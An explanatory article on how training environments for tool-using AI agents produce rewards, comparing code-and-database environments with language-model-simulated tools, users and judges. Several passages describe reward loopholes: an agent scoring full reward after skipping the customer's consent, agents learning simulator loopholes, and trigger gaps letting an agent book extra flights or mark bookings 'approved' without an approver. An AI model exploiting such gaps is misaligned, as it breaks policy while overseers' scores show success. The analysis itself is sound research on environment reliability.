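# Simulated Tools and Users versus Executable Environments as Reward Sources for Training AI Agents

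## What an agent training environment consists of and where its reward comes from

An AI agent is a large language model that acts as well as writes. It calls tools, such as functions that look up an order or cancel a flight, reads the results, and often talks to a customer between calls. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour that led to higher rewards more likely. In a live shop, a half-trained agent could issue thousands of unwanted refunds, so the attempts take place in a practice environment that imitates the shop, with its own records, tools and customers.

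The environment has four parts. The state is everything the environment currently records, such as orders, balances and files. The tools are the agent's only means of reading or changing that state. The user makes the request and answers the agent's questions. The scorer turns a finished attempt into a reward.

Developers can use ordinary code or a language model for each part of the environment, including the tools, the user and the scorer. An environment is executable if its tools are real code acting on a stored state, usually a database. A simulated tool instead uses a language model to read each call and write a plausible response. A simulated user is a language model that plays the customer from private instructions. The scorer can be a state check, which is a program that compares the final database with the required one, or a language-model judge, which reads the attempt and decides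 whether the agent did the task. Simulation is attractive mainly because a language model can start from a description of the tools, while developers have to write and debug code for every new shop or airline. The drawback is that the simulated shop may make mistakes of its own.

### States, actions and transitions

Four terms from reinforcement learning help explain where those mistakes enter. An action is a single tool call or message to the user by the agent. A transition is the resulting change of state, if any, and the response. The observation is the part of the transition the agent sees, which is the tool's output or the user's reply. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, with all its messages, tool calls and responses.

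*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a set of customer-service tasks in an invented shop and an invented airline, expresses these terms as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting without seeing the whole situation. Each task is a tuple (S, A, O, T, R, U), where S, A and O are the possible states, actions and observations, T: S × A → S × O is the transition function, R: S → [0, 1] is the reward function, and U is the set of possible user instructions. The state consists of the database, the user's private instructions and the conversation so far, with the last two making up the user's side.

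A tool call changes the database half through a Python function, so the same call on the same database always has the same result. A message to the user changes the other half, and the user's reply is a random sample from a language model. The agent sees neither half directly and chooses each action based on the history of its actions and observations. In their survey of the field, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) write this as a policy π(a | h), the probability of action a given history h.

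When a language model simulates the tools as well as the user, the tools' responses become random too. There is usually no database in this setup, so the only record of an earlier refund is the text of the rollout, and the model simulating the tools has to infer from that text what the shop's records would now contain.

### A refund task from start to finish

In one of τ-bench's retail tasks, a language model (GPT-4 in the original set-up) plays a customer called Mei Davis, following a short brief. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The brief also includes the line "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief." The agent can't see the brief, but it has the shop's written policy and 15 tools, seven of which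 can change the database.

The policy requires the agent to identify the customer first, by email or by name and postcode. The agent asks, the simulated user answers, and a lookup tool returns a customer number. Further calls return her profile and order #W2890441, which lists the bottle at $54.04. To price the exchange, the agent looks up the other versions of the bed and the chair and adds up the price differences, which come to $41.64. But the policy allows only one return or one exchange on a delivered order, not both, so the agent has to explain the choice and give the two amounts. The simulated user, following the brief, picks the return.

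The policy also requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes anything. The agent then calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and the credit card for the refund. The order's status in the database changes from "delivered" to "return requested". The simulated user has nothing left to ask and sends a stop signal, which ends the rollout.

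The scorer then computes the reward as the product of two checks, r = r_action × r_output, each of which is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the correct return would produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages to the user contain the required information, in this case the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The agent may look things up in any order and phrase its messages as it likes, but the reward is 0 if it sends the refund to a different payment method or omits the $41.64.

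A check this strict is fair only if the task has exactly one correct outcome, and most of the work on τ-bench went into ensuring this. If the brief didn't specify the payment method, for instance, the simulated user might name a different one each time, and the final database would vary through no fault of the agent. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 agent, examined the tasks with few or no successes, and rewrote ambiguous briefs. Some faults remained, and later versions of the benchmark corrected them.

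Yao and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for a good rollout. An agent that issued the return without waiting for the customer's yes would break the policy and still score 1, because the final database would be the same. When a task only requires looking things up, the database should not change, so an agent that does nothing passes the comparison. τ-bench covers such cases with the check on messages. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which treats every tool call as a read or a write on a database, instead requires the agent's calls and arguments to match the reference sequence exactly. It uses these checks to select examples for the agent to imitate, rather than as rewards in reinforcement learning.

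Another τ-bench rollout shows how stored state affects later tool calls. A customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The agent exchanges the keyboard first, which changes the order's status to "exchange requested". When it then tries to exchange the thermostat, the tool's code returns an error because the status is no longer "delivered". The agent should have put both items into one call. A simulated tool would have to identify the earlier exchange in the transcript and apply the rule to it. If it confirmed the second exchange instead, the agent's mistake would have no consequence.

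### From a reward to a training signal

A single reward of 1 or 0 says little about how to change the agent. Much of the work on tool-using agents relies on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning called DeepSeekMath. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with each other. Each rollout gets an advantage:

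A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If only one rollout in 16 succeeds, its advantage rises to about +3.87, so a rare success gets much more weight than a common one. When every rollout earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most with tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. GRPO has no critic, but *OR Else* (2026) cautions that the quality of the estimate then depends on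 the size of the group and the variety of its rewards.

This arithmetic has two consequences for simulated environments. First, every action in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training reinforces careless steps in a successful rollout along with the good ones. Second, the formula treats incorrect rewards the same as correct ones. If a scorer wrongly passes one rollout in a group of 16 and fails the other 15, that rollout gets the full +3.87.

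### The usual combinations

τ-bench is a hybrid. Its tools and its checks are code, and only its user is simulated. Yao and colleagues built it to test agents, but the same arrangement works for training them.

A second arrangement keeps the code tools but uses a language model to judge the result. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 1,000 small executable environments, each with its own database. For every task, a program compares the database before and after the rollout and extracts the relevant changes. A language-model judge then reads those changes and the rollout and decides whether the agent succeeded. The program doesn't give the verdict itself because machine-written environments have bugs and timeouts, and a rigid check can fail an agent for a fault in the environment. The agent receives the whole task at the start, so there is no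 simulated user.

In the most fully simulated environments, a language model supplies both the environment's responses and the reward. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Simia, in which OpenAI's o4-mini supplies both.

| Combination | Where tool responses come from | What decides the reward | Possible rewards | Example |
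|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tools, simulated user, state check | Python functions acting on a database | A program compares the final database with the required one and searches the agent's messages for required information | 1 or 0 | τ-bench (Yao and colleagues) |
| Code tools, judge that sees the state changes | Python functions acting on a database | A language model reads the rollout and a program's report on the database | 1 for completed, 0.1 for partly completed, 0 otherwise; −1 at a malformed tool call, which ends the rollout | Agent World Model (Wang and colleagues) |
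| Simulated tools, judge | A language model writes them | A language model reads the rollout | 1 or 0 | Simia (Li and colleagues) |

With each row down the table, less of the reward depends on something a program can verify. In the last row, there is no database to check. If the simulated tool reports a refund that the real shop would have refused, that report becomes part of the judge's evidence.

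### How simulators came into agent training

Researchers on spoken dialogue systems were building user simulators in the 1990s, long before language-model agents existed, because reinforcement learning needed far more conversations than real people would sit through. Early simulators predicted the user's next move from the system's last move alone and had no goal to keep them coherent. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, gave the simulator an agenda and trained a dialogue system against it. The system then performed well in tests with human subjects. Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, applied the idea to booking cinema tickets. Their simulated customer had a hidden goal (film, theatre, date, number of people) and followed hand-written rules, and a conversation counted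 as a success only if the agent booked the right tickets. Li and colleagues preferred rules because an agent can learn the loopholes of a simulator that is itself a learned model, and the success rate then overstates the agent's ability.

Simulated tools appeared in 2023, first as a way to generate examples for models to imitate. In *ToolAlpaca*, Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023) had language models play the user, the assistant and the tool, and collected 3,938 examples covering more than 400 tools without running any of them. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) instead made 469,585 calls to real online services. (Wang and colleagues list ToolLLM among the projects with simulated responses, but these calls contradict that.) Real services proved too unreliable for a benchmark. When Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) retested the collection in *StableToolBench*, only 44.4% of calls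 still worked. Their replacement looks for a stored response first, then tries the real service, and if both fail, has GPT-4 imitate the service from its documentation and up to five recorded calls. Around the same time, *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* introduced ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates tools so that testers can look for dangerous behaviour, such as leaking private data, without building the tools first.

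In 2025, simulated tools came into use in reinforcement learning itself, with Simia as an early case. Developers can filter unrealistic responses out of a set of examples before training. In reinforcement learning, however, the agent keeps generating new situations and the simulator must respond to each one immediately, so its errors directly affect the rewards. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In February 2026, *CM2* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, called simulation by language models "the dominant paradigm" for such environments. Wang and colleagues, writing the same month, considered it unreliable, because the models invent state changes, and expensive, because each step of every rollout may need another call to a large model.

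## Environments whose tools run on code and databases

A language model can also write a shop's software once, before training, and the code then produces the tools' responses without the model. The result is an executable environment like τ-bench's, but developers can produce hundreds of them this way. Running the code takes little time compared with running the agent. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoForge* that the environment took up about a seventh of the time in reinforcement learning, and language models took up the rest.

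### What code guarantees and what it leaves open

Code always returns the same result for the same call on the same database, so GRPO can compare attempts fairly. At each training step, Wang and colleagues start 1,024 copies of their environments, give each rollout its own copy of the database, and restore the original afterwards. All 16 attempts at a task therefore start with the same records and tools, and if one succeeds and another fails, the difference comes from the agent's actions.

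Changes to the database also persist. A refund issued in the third call is still recorded at the thirtieth, even if the refund is no longer in the agent's context. A call that breaks a coded rule fails, as the attempt to exchange the thermostat after the keyboard did.

These guarantees have limits. Agent World Model's imitation of Spotify stamps each new playlist with the current time, so two identical rollouts leave slightly different databases, and a state check has to ignore such fields. An environment also enforces only the rules written into its code.

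The code can also be wrong. A refund function with a mistaken formula pays the wrong amount every time, and an agent can learn to rely on the error. The answer key, which specifies what the final database should contain, is created separately and can have its own mistakes.

Environments that run on code can still be unrealistic. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *EnvScaler* that language models invented their environments' business rules, records and tasks, and that the environments lack the delays, network trouble and error patterns of real systems. Agent World Model databases average 129 records in 18.5 tables, or about seven per table. An agent could learn to list every order and read through them all, which would be impractical in a shop with a million orders. Fang and colleagues offer some contrary evidence. They generated databases and code for τ-bench's own domains,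 inspected the results by hand and found them highly consistent with the official versions, although τ-bench's shop and airline are also invented.

### From a website's name to a working environment

Agent World Model needs little human input beyond a list of 100 popular websites. GPT-5 does the rest in roughly the order a software team would follow. It identifies what users want, designs the database, and then writes the tools.

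It first expands the 100 names into 1,000 scenarios, some of them real services (Gmail, GitHub) and some invented, such as software for a veterinary practice. A language-model filter drops sites people mainly read, such as news sites, because the tasks require creating and changing records. Another filter removes near-duplicates, and a cap on each category keeps online shops from crowding out other categories.

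GPT-5 then writes ten tasks for each scenario. Each task includes every detail the agent needs, because there is no user to ask. One task in the Spotify environment is to find the song "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and save it to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes". In every task, the customer is already logged in, and no task requires clicking through pages.

GPT-5 infers from the tasks which tables the database needs, such as users, artists, tracks and playlists, and writes the commands that create them in SQLite, a database system that stores each database in a single file. It then adds sample data so that each task can be completed. In this case, both the song and the "Driving Vibes" playlist have to exist.

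GPT-5 then drafts a specification of each tool's name, inputs and outputs before writing any tool code, because environments with more than 30 tools were often inconsistent when it wrote the code directly. The Spotify environment has 45 tools and about 2,400 lines of Python. The agent uses the tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to software.

Finally, GPT-5 writes each task's verification code, the program that reports database changes to the judge. For the Spotify task, the code reports whether the playlist exists, which songs were added to it, and whether "Blinding Lights" is one of them. GPT-5 also gives the judge a written description of what would count as success or failure.

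If generated code crashes at any stage, another language model call summarises the error and GPT-5 tries again, up to five times. Wang and colleagues accept a database even if up to 10% of its tables or sample records fail. The finished environment must start, respond to a health check and list its tools. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their self-correction lacks a deeper check of meaning, so a tool can pass these tests without working as described.

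The finished collection has 1,000 environments, 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks. Wang and colleagues give the costs per 100 samples:

| Stage | Success rate | Cost per 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | not given | $0.43 |
| Tasks | not given | $0.56 |
| Database tables | 88.3% | $3.59 |
| Sample data | 88.2% | $13.75 |
| Tool specification | not given | $23.74 |
| Tool code | 86.8% | $12.81 |
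| Verification code | not given | $2.21 |
| Total | | $57.09 |

If a sample is one environment, each costs about 57 cents and the whole collection about $570, which developers pay only once.

### Other sources of tasks and answer keys

EnvScaler reverses this order and builds each environment before writing its tasks. Song and colleagues take existing collections of tasks and have a language model infer what kind of system each task belongs to, then write that system in Python. Two language-model agents test the system for 100 rounds. One calls the tools, sometimes with deliberately bad requests, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The other reads the tool's source code, its response and the change of state, and decides whether the tool behaved correctly. Song and colleagues kept the 191 environments that scored at least 85%. A language model then fills the databases and writes about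 7,000 tasks. Each environment costs about $1, three quarters of it for testing, and each task costs about 6 cents.

For each task, the model also writes a checklist and a small function to check each item against the final state. The reward is the share of functions that pass, so an agent that meets three of four conditions gets 0.75, where τ-bench would give it 0. The agent gets credit for partial progress, but also for any condition that was already true at the start.

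Fang and colleagues' AgentScaler starts from more than 30,000 existing tool descriptions. An algorithm links tools with similar parameters and groups them into more than 1,000 domains, each with its own database. To create a task, the system follows a path through linked tools, runs the calls and records the resulting database. Cai and colleagues build on this method in AutoForge, but with only 10 environments and 1,078 difficult tasks. They combine several paths into one task and add steps that require reasoning, such as totalling the prices that an earlier call returned. During reinforcement learning, the agent gets a reward of 1 if its final database matches the recorded one and 0 otherwise, whatever calls it made.

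An answer key made by running reference calls is reachable, because those calls have already produced it. A checker that a language model writes from a task description may require an outcome that no calls can produce. The outcome recorded from the reference calls may still not match the request. If the request is vague, several outcomes may be reasonable, but only one of them earns the reward.

Large developers also use generated environments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an agent that built 1,827 of them. The agent wrote the tools as functions and produced a solution and a verification function for each task. It then gradually made the task harder, updated the solution and the verification to match, and added tools when the existing ones were not enough. For programming tasks, DeepSeek collected millions of pairs of problem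 reports and proposed fixes from GitHub and had another agent build environments for them. Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek released neither the general environments nor the pipeline that produced them, so outsiders can't check how many are faulty.

Some developers combine both kinds of tools. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, replaces some real services with code that follows fixed rules and others with language models.

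### Policy rules that the database enforces

If a shop's rules are written into the tools' code, every tool that handles an order needs its own check, and the agent can break a rule through any tool that lacks one. To avoid this, *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules into the database as triggers, which are small programs that the database runs automatically when something tries to change a particular table. A trigger can run before the change and reject it, or run afterwards and update related records.

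One of their examples is a travel portal for company employees, where only directors and vice-presidents may fly business class. If an agent tries to add a business-class booking for a junior employee, a trigger looks up the employee's level and stops the operation before the database stores the booking. The agent learns which rule it broke from the error message, "Only DIRECTOR/VP level can book non-ECONOMY class". If a permitted booking costs more than the employee's limit, a second trigger normally creates a request for a manager's approval. Another trigger checks that an agent cancelling a flight late records a refund of exactly half the price.

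To create the answer key, two language models play a client and a consultant in this environment, and the database at the end of their session becomes the required state. Zeng and colleagues then measure the agent's progress towards it. Let D₀ be the number of rows in which the starting database differs from the required one, and Dₜ the number after turn t, leaving out timestamps and automatically numbered identifiers. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, progress is:

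Pₜ = 1 − min(Dₜ, D₀) / D₀

If four rows differ at the start and the agent corrects one, progress rises from 0 to 0.25. Each action earns the change in progress, Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁, but an attempt rejected by a trigger gets a fixed penalty instead. Ordinary GRPO treats all turns alike, but Zeng and colleagues add any negative reward to the advantage of the turn that caused it, so a forbidden booking is penalized even in a rollout that ends well.

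The triggers are generated code too, and the published ones have gaps. The travel policy allows at most three flights per trip, and a trigger rejects a new flight once the trip's counter reaches three. But the published triggers update the counter only when a booking's status changes, not when the agent books a flight, so the agent could add more than three. The policy also says that only a manager or someone more senior can approve an expensive flight, but the trigger checks the approver's rank only if the approver field, which starts empty, has been filled in. An agent that sets the status to "approved" without naming an approver would get past the triggers. Zeng and colleagues use a language model to compare the triggers with the policy, but it evidently doesn't catch every gap.

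A rule may be odd even when it is enforced correctly. The original description of the portal treats last-minute bookings as policy violations. The expanded policy, which a language model wrote, calls them emergencies and exempts them from a manager's approval, so an employee can avoid needing approval by booking late. Triggers can't enforce some other rules, such as getting the customer's explicit yes, because the conversation isn't in the database.

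LOGIGEN's largest agent solved 79.5% of the tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, up from 40.7% before training. The experiments vary the training stages and the advantage calculation but never remove the triggers, so it's unclear how much the triggers contributed.

### How often generated environments are broken

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review a sample of 100 environments from Agent World Model and EnvScaler. The models looked for bugs and for blocked tasks, which a fault in the environment makes impossible.

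| | Agent World Model, by GPT-5.1 | Agent World Model, by Claude | EnvScaler, by GPT-5.1 | EnvScaler, by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments with bugs | 74% | 83% | 88% | 83% |
| Bugs per environment | 4.13 | 2.70 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Blocked tasks | 14.0% | 11.5% | 57.1% | 46.8% |

Most environments in both collections have bugs, though a bug may affect only one tool, and only in rare cases. Agent World Model has more bugs per environment but also three times as much code, so it has fewer per line. Wang and colleagues also inspected their own environments by hand. They attribute 44% of the bugs to unusual inputs that the code doesn't handle, such as missing values, and another 14% to operations that conflict with the database's constraints. Their instructions to GPT-5 may have contributed to the input-handling bugs, because they ruled out exception handlers and "defensive programming".

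The figures for EnvScaler are hard to reconcile with those of Song and colleagues, who also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a reviewer and report average scores above 8.5 for the correctness and robustness of the code. The two reviews probably measured different things. Song and colleagues checked whether the tools work, but a task can be impossible even with working tools if none of them does what the task requires or if a necessary record is missing. Agent World Model builds its database and tools to fit the tasks, so a lower share of blocked tasks is plausible. Still, the comparison comes from the developers of one of the two systems and relies on language models' judgments, and the reviewers differ by ten percentage points on EnvScaler's share of blocked tasks.

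About 4% of training rollouts in Agent World Model hit an environment error. This is lower than the share of blocked tasks, perhaps because many of them never produce an error. For example, if a record is missing, the search tool correctly returns nothing, and the agent appears to have failed.

A broken tool can cause reinforcement learning to penalise the correct action. Suppose a tool crashes on every valid request, and 12 of 16 attempts call it correctly. Agent World Model ends those attempts with a reward of 0. The other four do some preparatory work but never call the tool, and the judge gives them 0.1 for partial completion. The group's mean reward is 0.025 and its standard deviation is about 0.043, so the 12 correct attempts get an advantage of −0.58 and the four incomplete ones get +1.73. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these advantages are the same as if the four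 had fully succeeded. Training then makes the correct call less likely. If all 16 attempts had received 0, the task would only have wasted computing time.

The agent avoids the −1 for a malformed call, but a 0 still counts as a failure when GRPO compares the attempts. Cai and colleagues handle a related problem by excluding rollouts spoiled by a simulated user's mistake, and developers could also exclude rollouts spoiled by environment errors that they detect.

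Blocked tasks can also be mistaken for hard ones. Wang and colleagues trained three agents that never solved 23.7% to 28.2% of their training tasks, and they take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging. If 11.5% to 14% of the tasks are blocked, around half of the unsolved ones may be impossible.

An agent can nevertheless learn from a collection with many blocked tasks. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter EnvScaler agent solved 39.4% of τ²-bench tasks, compared with 33.5% for the Agent World Model agent of the same size and 26.4% for the untrained model. Part of the gain may come from EnvScaler's other training stage, in which the agent imitates both the successes and failures of a stronger model. Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler's starting tasks overlap with τ²-bench. On BFCLv3, a broad test of tool calling, the EnvScaler agent scored 36.8, well below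 the untrained model's 53.8.

### Judging with and without the database

Wang and colleagues also compared three ways of scoring rollouts in training. In the first, a language-model judge reads only the rollout. In the second, code checks the changes to the database and the agent's final answer, and gives a score of 1 or 0. In the third, which is Agent World Model's usual method, the judge reads both the rollout and the code's report. The agents were Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the table includes their scores before training. MCP-Universe is a set of tasks on real online services.

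| Model | Scoring in training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, one attempt (%) | τ²-bench, four attempts allowed (%) | MCP-Universe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 54.92 | 15.83 | 34.89 | 6.15 |
| 4B | Judge only | 51.92 | 15.65 | 35.97 | 6.70 |
| 4B | Code only | 55.66 | 14.93 | 32.01 | 6.15 |
| 4B | Judge with code's report | 64.50 | 22.57 | 43.89 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Untrained | 53.83 | 26.44 | 50.72 | 6.70 |
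| 8B | Judge only | 55.46 | 26.44 | 52.52 | 10.62 |
| 8B | Code only | 60.00 | 29.59 | 52.88 | 5.59 |
| 8B | Judge with code's report | 65.94 | 33.45 | 55.40 | 11.17 |
| 14B | Untrained | 61.25 | 36.69 | 55.40 | 8.38 |
| 14B | Judge only | 65.44 | 31.03 | 55.76 | 10.62 |
| 14B | Code only | 65.04 | 29.50 | 53.60 | 8.38 |
| 14B | Judge with code's report | 70.18 | 39.03 | 57.19 | 12.29 |

Scoring by the judge given the code's report produced the best results on every measure at every model size, except for a tie on MCP-Universe with the smallest model. The scoring method can determine whether training helps at all. At 14 billion parameters, training with either the judge alone or the code alone made the agent worse at τ²-bench on a single attempt. Some of the other gaps are negligible. The MCP-Universe percentages imply a test of 179 tasks, so the difference between 10.62% and 11.17% is one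 task.

Wang and colleagues' results don't support their claim that code alone improves on the judge alone. Code alone is ahead in only four of the 12 comparisons, three of them with the 8-billion-parameter model.

Their case studies help explain why code alone did not perform best. In one, the agent had to create a routine. The rollout showed that it had achieved the required result, but the database looked the same before and after, so code that expected a change would have reported a failure. The verification code for the Spotify task has the same weakness. It reports "Blinding Lights" as added only if the song was missing at the start, so if the song was already in the playlist, an agent that correctly left it there would appear to have failed.

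The judge alone is prone to the opposite mistake. In another case, a misleading tool error led the agent to duplicate an event and add a session to the copy. Every later call succeeded, so the rollout looked convincing. Only the code's report showed that the original event hadn't changed.

The comparison does not fully isolate the source of the reward, because the usual method also gives 0.1 for partial completion, while code alone gives only 1 or 0. This difference may explain some of the gap. The result comes from checkers that a language model wrote for environments with many bugs, so it is weak evidence about state checks that people have tested task by task.

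A judge also adds noise, even when it has the code's report. Wang and colleagues had three models judge the same 100 rollouts five times each and counted how often at least one of a model's five verdicts differed from the majority. This reward flip rate was 9.2% for GPT-5.1, 18.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% for Qwen3.5, an open model. A state check on the same database would give the same verdict every time. The flip rate measures only consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake five times has a flip rate of zero. The three models did not include GPT-5, which scored the rollouts in training at about $1.80 per step.

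### Faults in hand-written state checks

People also write faulty answer keys. Some faults remained in τ-bench despite its developers' rewrites, and τ²-bench refined the retail and airline tasks and added a telecom company, as Zeng and colleagues describe. According to Wang and colleagues, τ²-bench also misjudged some rollouts, as did WebArena, which tests agents on imitation websites, and SWE-bench, which tests them on software bugs. Later revisions of all three corrected such verdicts, and Wang and colleagues ran their own tests on the corrected τ²-bench, known as the verified version.

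Such faults do more damage in training than in testing. If an answer key requires a refund to the wrong card, a competent agent fails that one task in a test, but an agent in training is rewarded for sending the refund to the wrong card every time it repeats the task, because the check is code and always gives the same result.

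## Environments whose tool responses a language model writes

An agent that uses simulated tools continues as if the orders and refunds in their responses existed, although no shop software runs.

### Why developers simulate tools

Real services are often too slow and restricted for reinforcement learning, which can require millions of calls. *GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites web search services that take two to three seconds per query and may allow only 100 queries a minute. At that rate, a million searches would take about a week. Many services also charge for each call, and developers have to adapt their code whenever a service changes.

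If an agent deletes an item on a real website, the item is gone for the next attempt, and most such environments have no reliable way to reset (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*). Other systems are private, or nobody has built them. The training dialogues in *CM2* involve more than 5,000 tools that the agent can't run, because a language model generated the dialogues.

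An imitation in code avoids most of these problems too, and can be cheap, as Agent World Model showed. Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues at Apple (2026) argue in *Simulate to Generalize* that developers would still have to fill every imitation with varied, realistic data. Language models can generate that data as well, although Agent World Model's databases were small. The stronger argument for simulation is that some tools are hard to imitate in code. A search engine, for example, has to return sensible results for any query, and a language model can draw on what it learned in training to produce them.

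Simulators also make rare events easy to produce. A developer can describe in one sentence a full disk or an intermittent fault, or have a tool return only half of its results so that the agent must request the rest. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives scale and control as the reasons for using simulators and explicitly rules out lower cost as a reason.

Other large companies have tried the method. Microsoft researchers helped develop Simia, and most of Chen's team worked at Meta. According to Lee and colleagues, NVIDIA used simulated tools to generate data for Nemotron 3 Super, an open model. The rollouts in that data average only five steps, and NVIDIA took the general-purpose tools from existing datasets or wrote them by hand.

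### How Simia responds to a tool call

In Simia's reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues give o4-mini a prompt containing the tool specifications, the company's policy, the response format, one reference rollout, the conversation so far and the agent's latest message. The reference rollout comes from an environment with working tools, so it includes some real tool responses.

When the agent calls a tool, o4-mini first checks the call's format and returns an error if it is malformed. Otherwise, it uses a related result from the reference rollout if there is one, or writes a reasonable result based on the call. When the agent is waiting for the customer, o4-mini writes the customer's next message, roughly following the reference. It ends the conversation when the task seems complete.

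o4-mini then scores the attempt using a second prompt. It reads the policy and the whole conversation, and checks whether the agent understood the task, followed the rules, and formatted its calls and handled the responses correctly. An agent that satisfies the customer by breaking the policy should get a reward of 0. This prompt leaves out the reference rollout, so o4-mini has no correct outcome to compare the attempt with.

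In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the agent looks up the customer nina_cho_7712, but the reference rollout contains no such lookup. The simulator's reasoning includes a plan to use what the reservation details reveal and fill the other fields with "plausible data". The response lists an email address, a home at 123 Main St in New York, a birth date of 22 March 1990, a credit card, a "regular" membership and a reservation number. The customer number comes from the agent's call, and the reservation number presumably comes from the earlier details. The street address and birth date look invented, but the agent can't tell which fields are invented and which aren't.

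An invented address may do no harm, but an invented membership level can change the correct action, for example if the number of free bags depends on it. Li and colleagues also run o4-mini at a temperature of 1.0, which lets its output vary, so the same customer could be a gold member in one of the 16 attempts at the task but not in another. GRPO would then compare attempts at effectively different tasks.

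For office tasks, such as editing calendars and spreadsheets, the prompt instead lists the valid actions and includes a slot for "Testbed Data of the task". This slot is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' statement that Simia works without the real environment's data. The simulated office also gives more helpful feedback than the real one. When the agent tries to schedule an event at a bad time, the original environment returns a short, fixed failure message, while o4-mini may explain that the event overlaps with a lunch break. Such explanations make it easier for the agent to correct itself in training than in the original environment.

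### Whole rollouts and live responses

Simia has a separate method, Simia-SFT, that produces examples for a model to imitate in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In a single call, GPT-5 or o4-mini writes a complete rollout, including the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the tool responses. Li and colleagues expanded about 5,000 customer-service examples into 90,000 this way, and 76 office examples into 30,000.

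A language model screens the original examples for completeness and logic, but only code checks the new ones, repairing faulty formatting and discarding rollouts that call unavailable tools. A rollout can pass these checks even if a refund shown in one tool response is missing from the next. The agent is trained to predict only its own turns, so it learns to act on the invented responses but not to write them.

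When one model writes both sides of a rollout, awkward requests may never come up. In Simia-RL, the reinforcement-learning method, o4-mini responds live to whatever the agent does, including its mistakes. Li and colleagues first train the agent on written rollouts, then run 64 steps of reinforcement learning with live responses.

### Where the simulator keeps the state

A simulator without a database can infer a shop's records from the conversation, start from a written description, or rewrite a record after every action.

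Simia's customer-service simulator relies on the conversation, and so does SimSAT, an Apple pipeline that generates rollouts for a model to imitate. For SimSAT, Lee and colleagues had language models invent 65 applications, 1,062 tools and thousands of tasks from the names of 12 domains, such as finance and travel. GLM-5.1, an open model, then generated both the agent's actions and the tools' responses. To write each tool response, it read the tool's specification, the call, the task, a virtual user's contact details, the date and time, and the earlier calls to the same application with their responses.

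In one rollout, the agent has to remove every item over $20 from a food-delivery cart. The cart doesn't exist until the agent requests it, at which point the simulator generates five items, including a ribeye at $28.99 and salmon at $24.50. The subtotal is $112.45, the delivery fee $3.99, the tax $9.56 and the total $126.00. The agent removes the ribeye and then the salmon, and the simulator returns new totals of $94.54 and $67.96. When the agent views the cart again, both items are gone and the remaining prices add up. The tax is 8.5% of the subtotal throughout, although no one specified a rate. A program could calculate the tax in one line, but the simulator has to infer the rate from its own earlier response.

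Lee and colleagues check the simulator's inputs and outputs. Code rejects calls with missing arguments or arguments of the wrong type before they reach the simulator, and then checks that each response has the required format. The same language model that wrote the response judges whether it agrees with earlier ones, and rewrites it if not. Retries came to about 4% of calls in the half of the dataset where the agent writes Python. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judges each completed rollout three times, and Lee and colleagues keep those that pass at least twice. In the Python half, 10,509 tasks yielded 6,265 usable rollouts.

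The history covers only one application at a time, which keeps the prompts short. If the agent pays for dinner in a delivery app and then opens a banking app, the simulator has no record of the payment unless the task mentions it.

Storing responses can make a simulator more consistent between attempts, but less accurate when something changes during an attempt. SynthAgent, as Lee and colleagues describe it, saves the response to each call and returns it whenever the agent repeats that call in the same task. Nina Cho would be the same in every attempt, but if the agent viewed the cart, removed the ribeye and viewed the cart again, the ribeye would still be there. *CM2* also reuses responses. If a call's name and arguments exactly match one in the original dialogue, the agent gets the recorded response, which a language model made up. Otherwise, a language model writes a new response, using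 other calls from the dialogue as examples.

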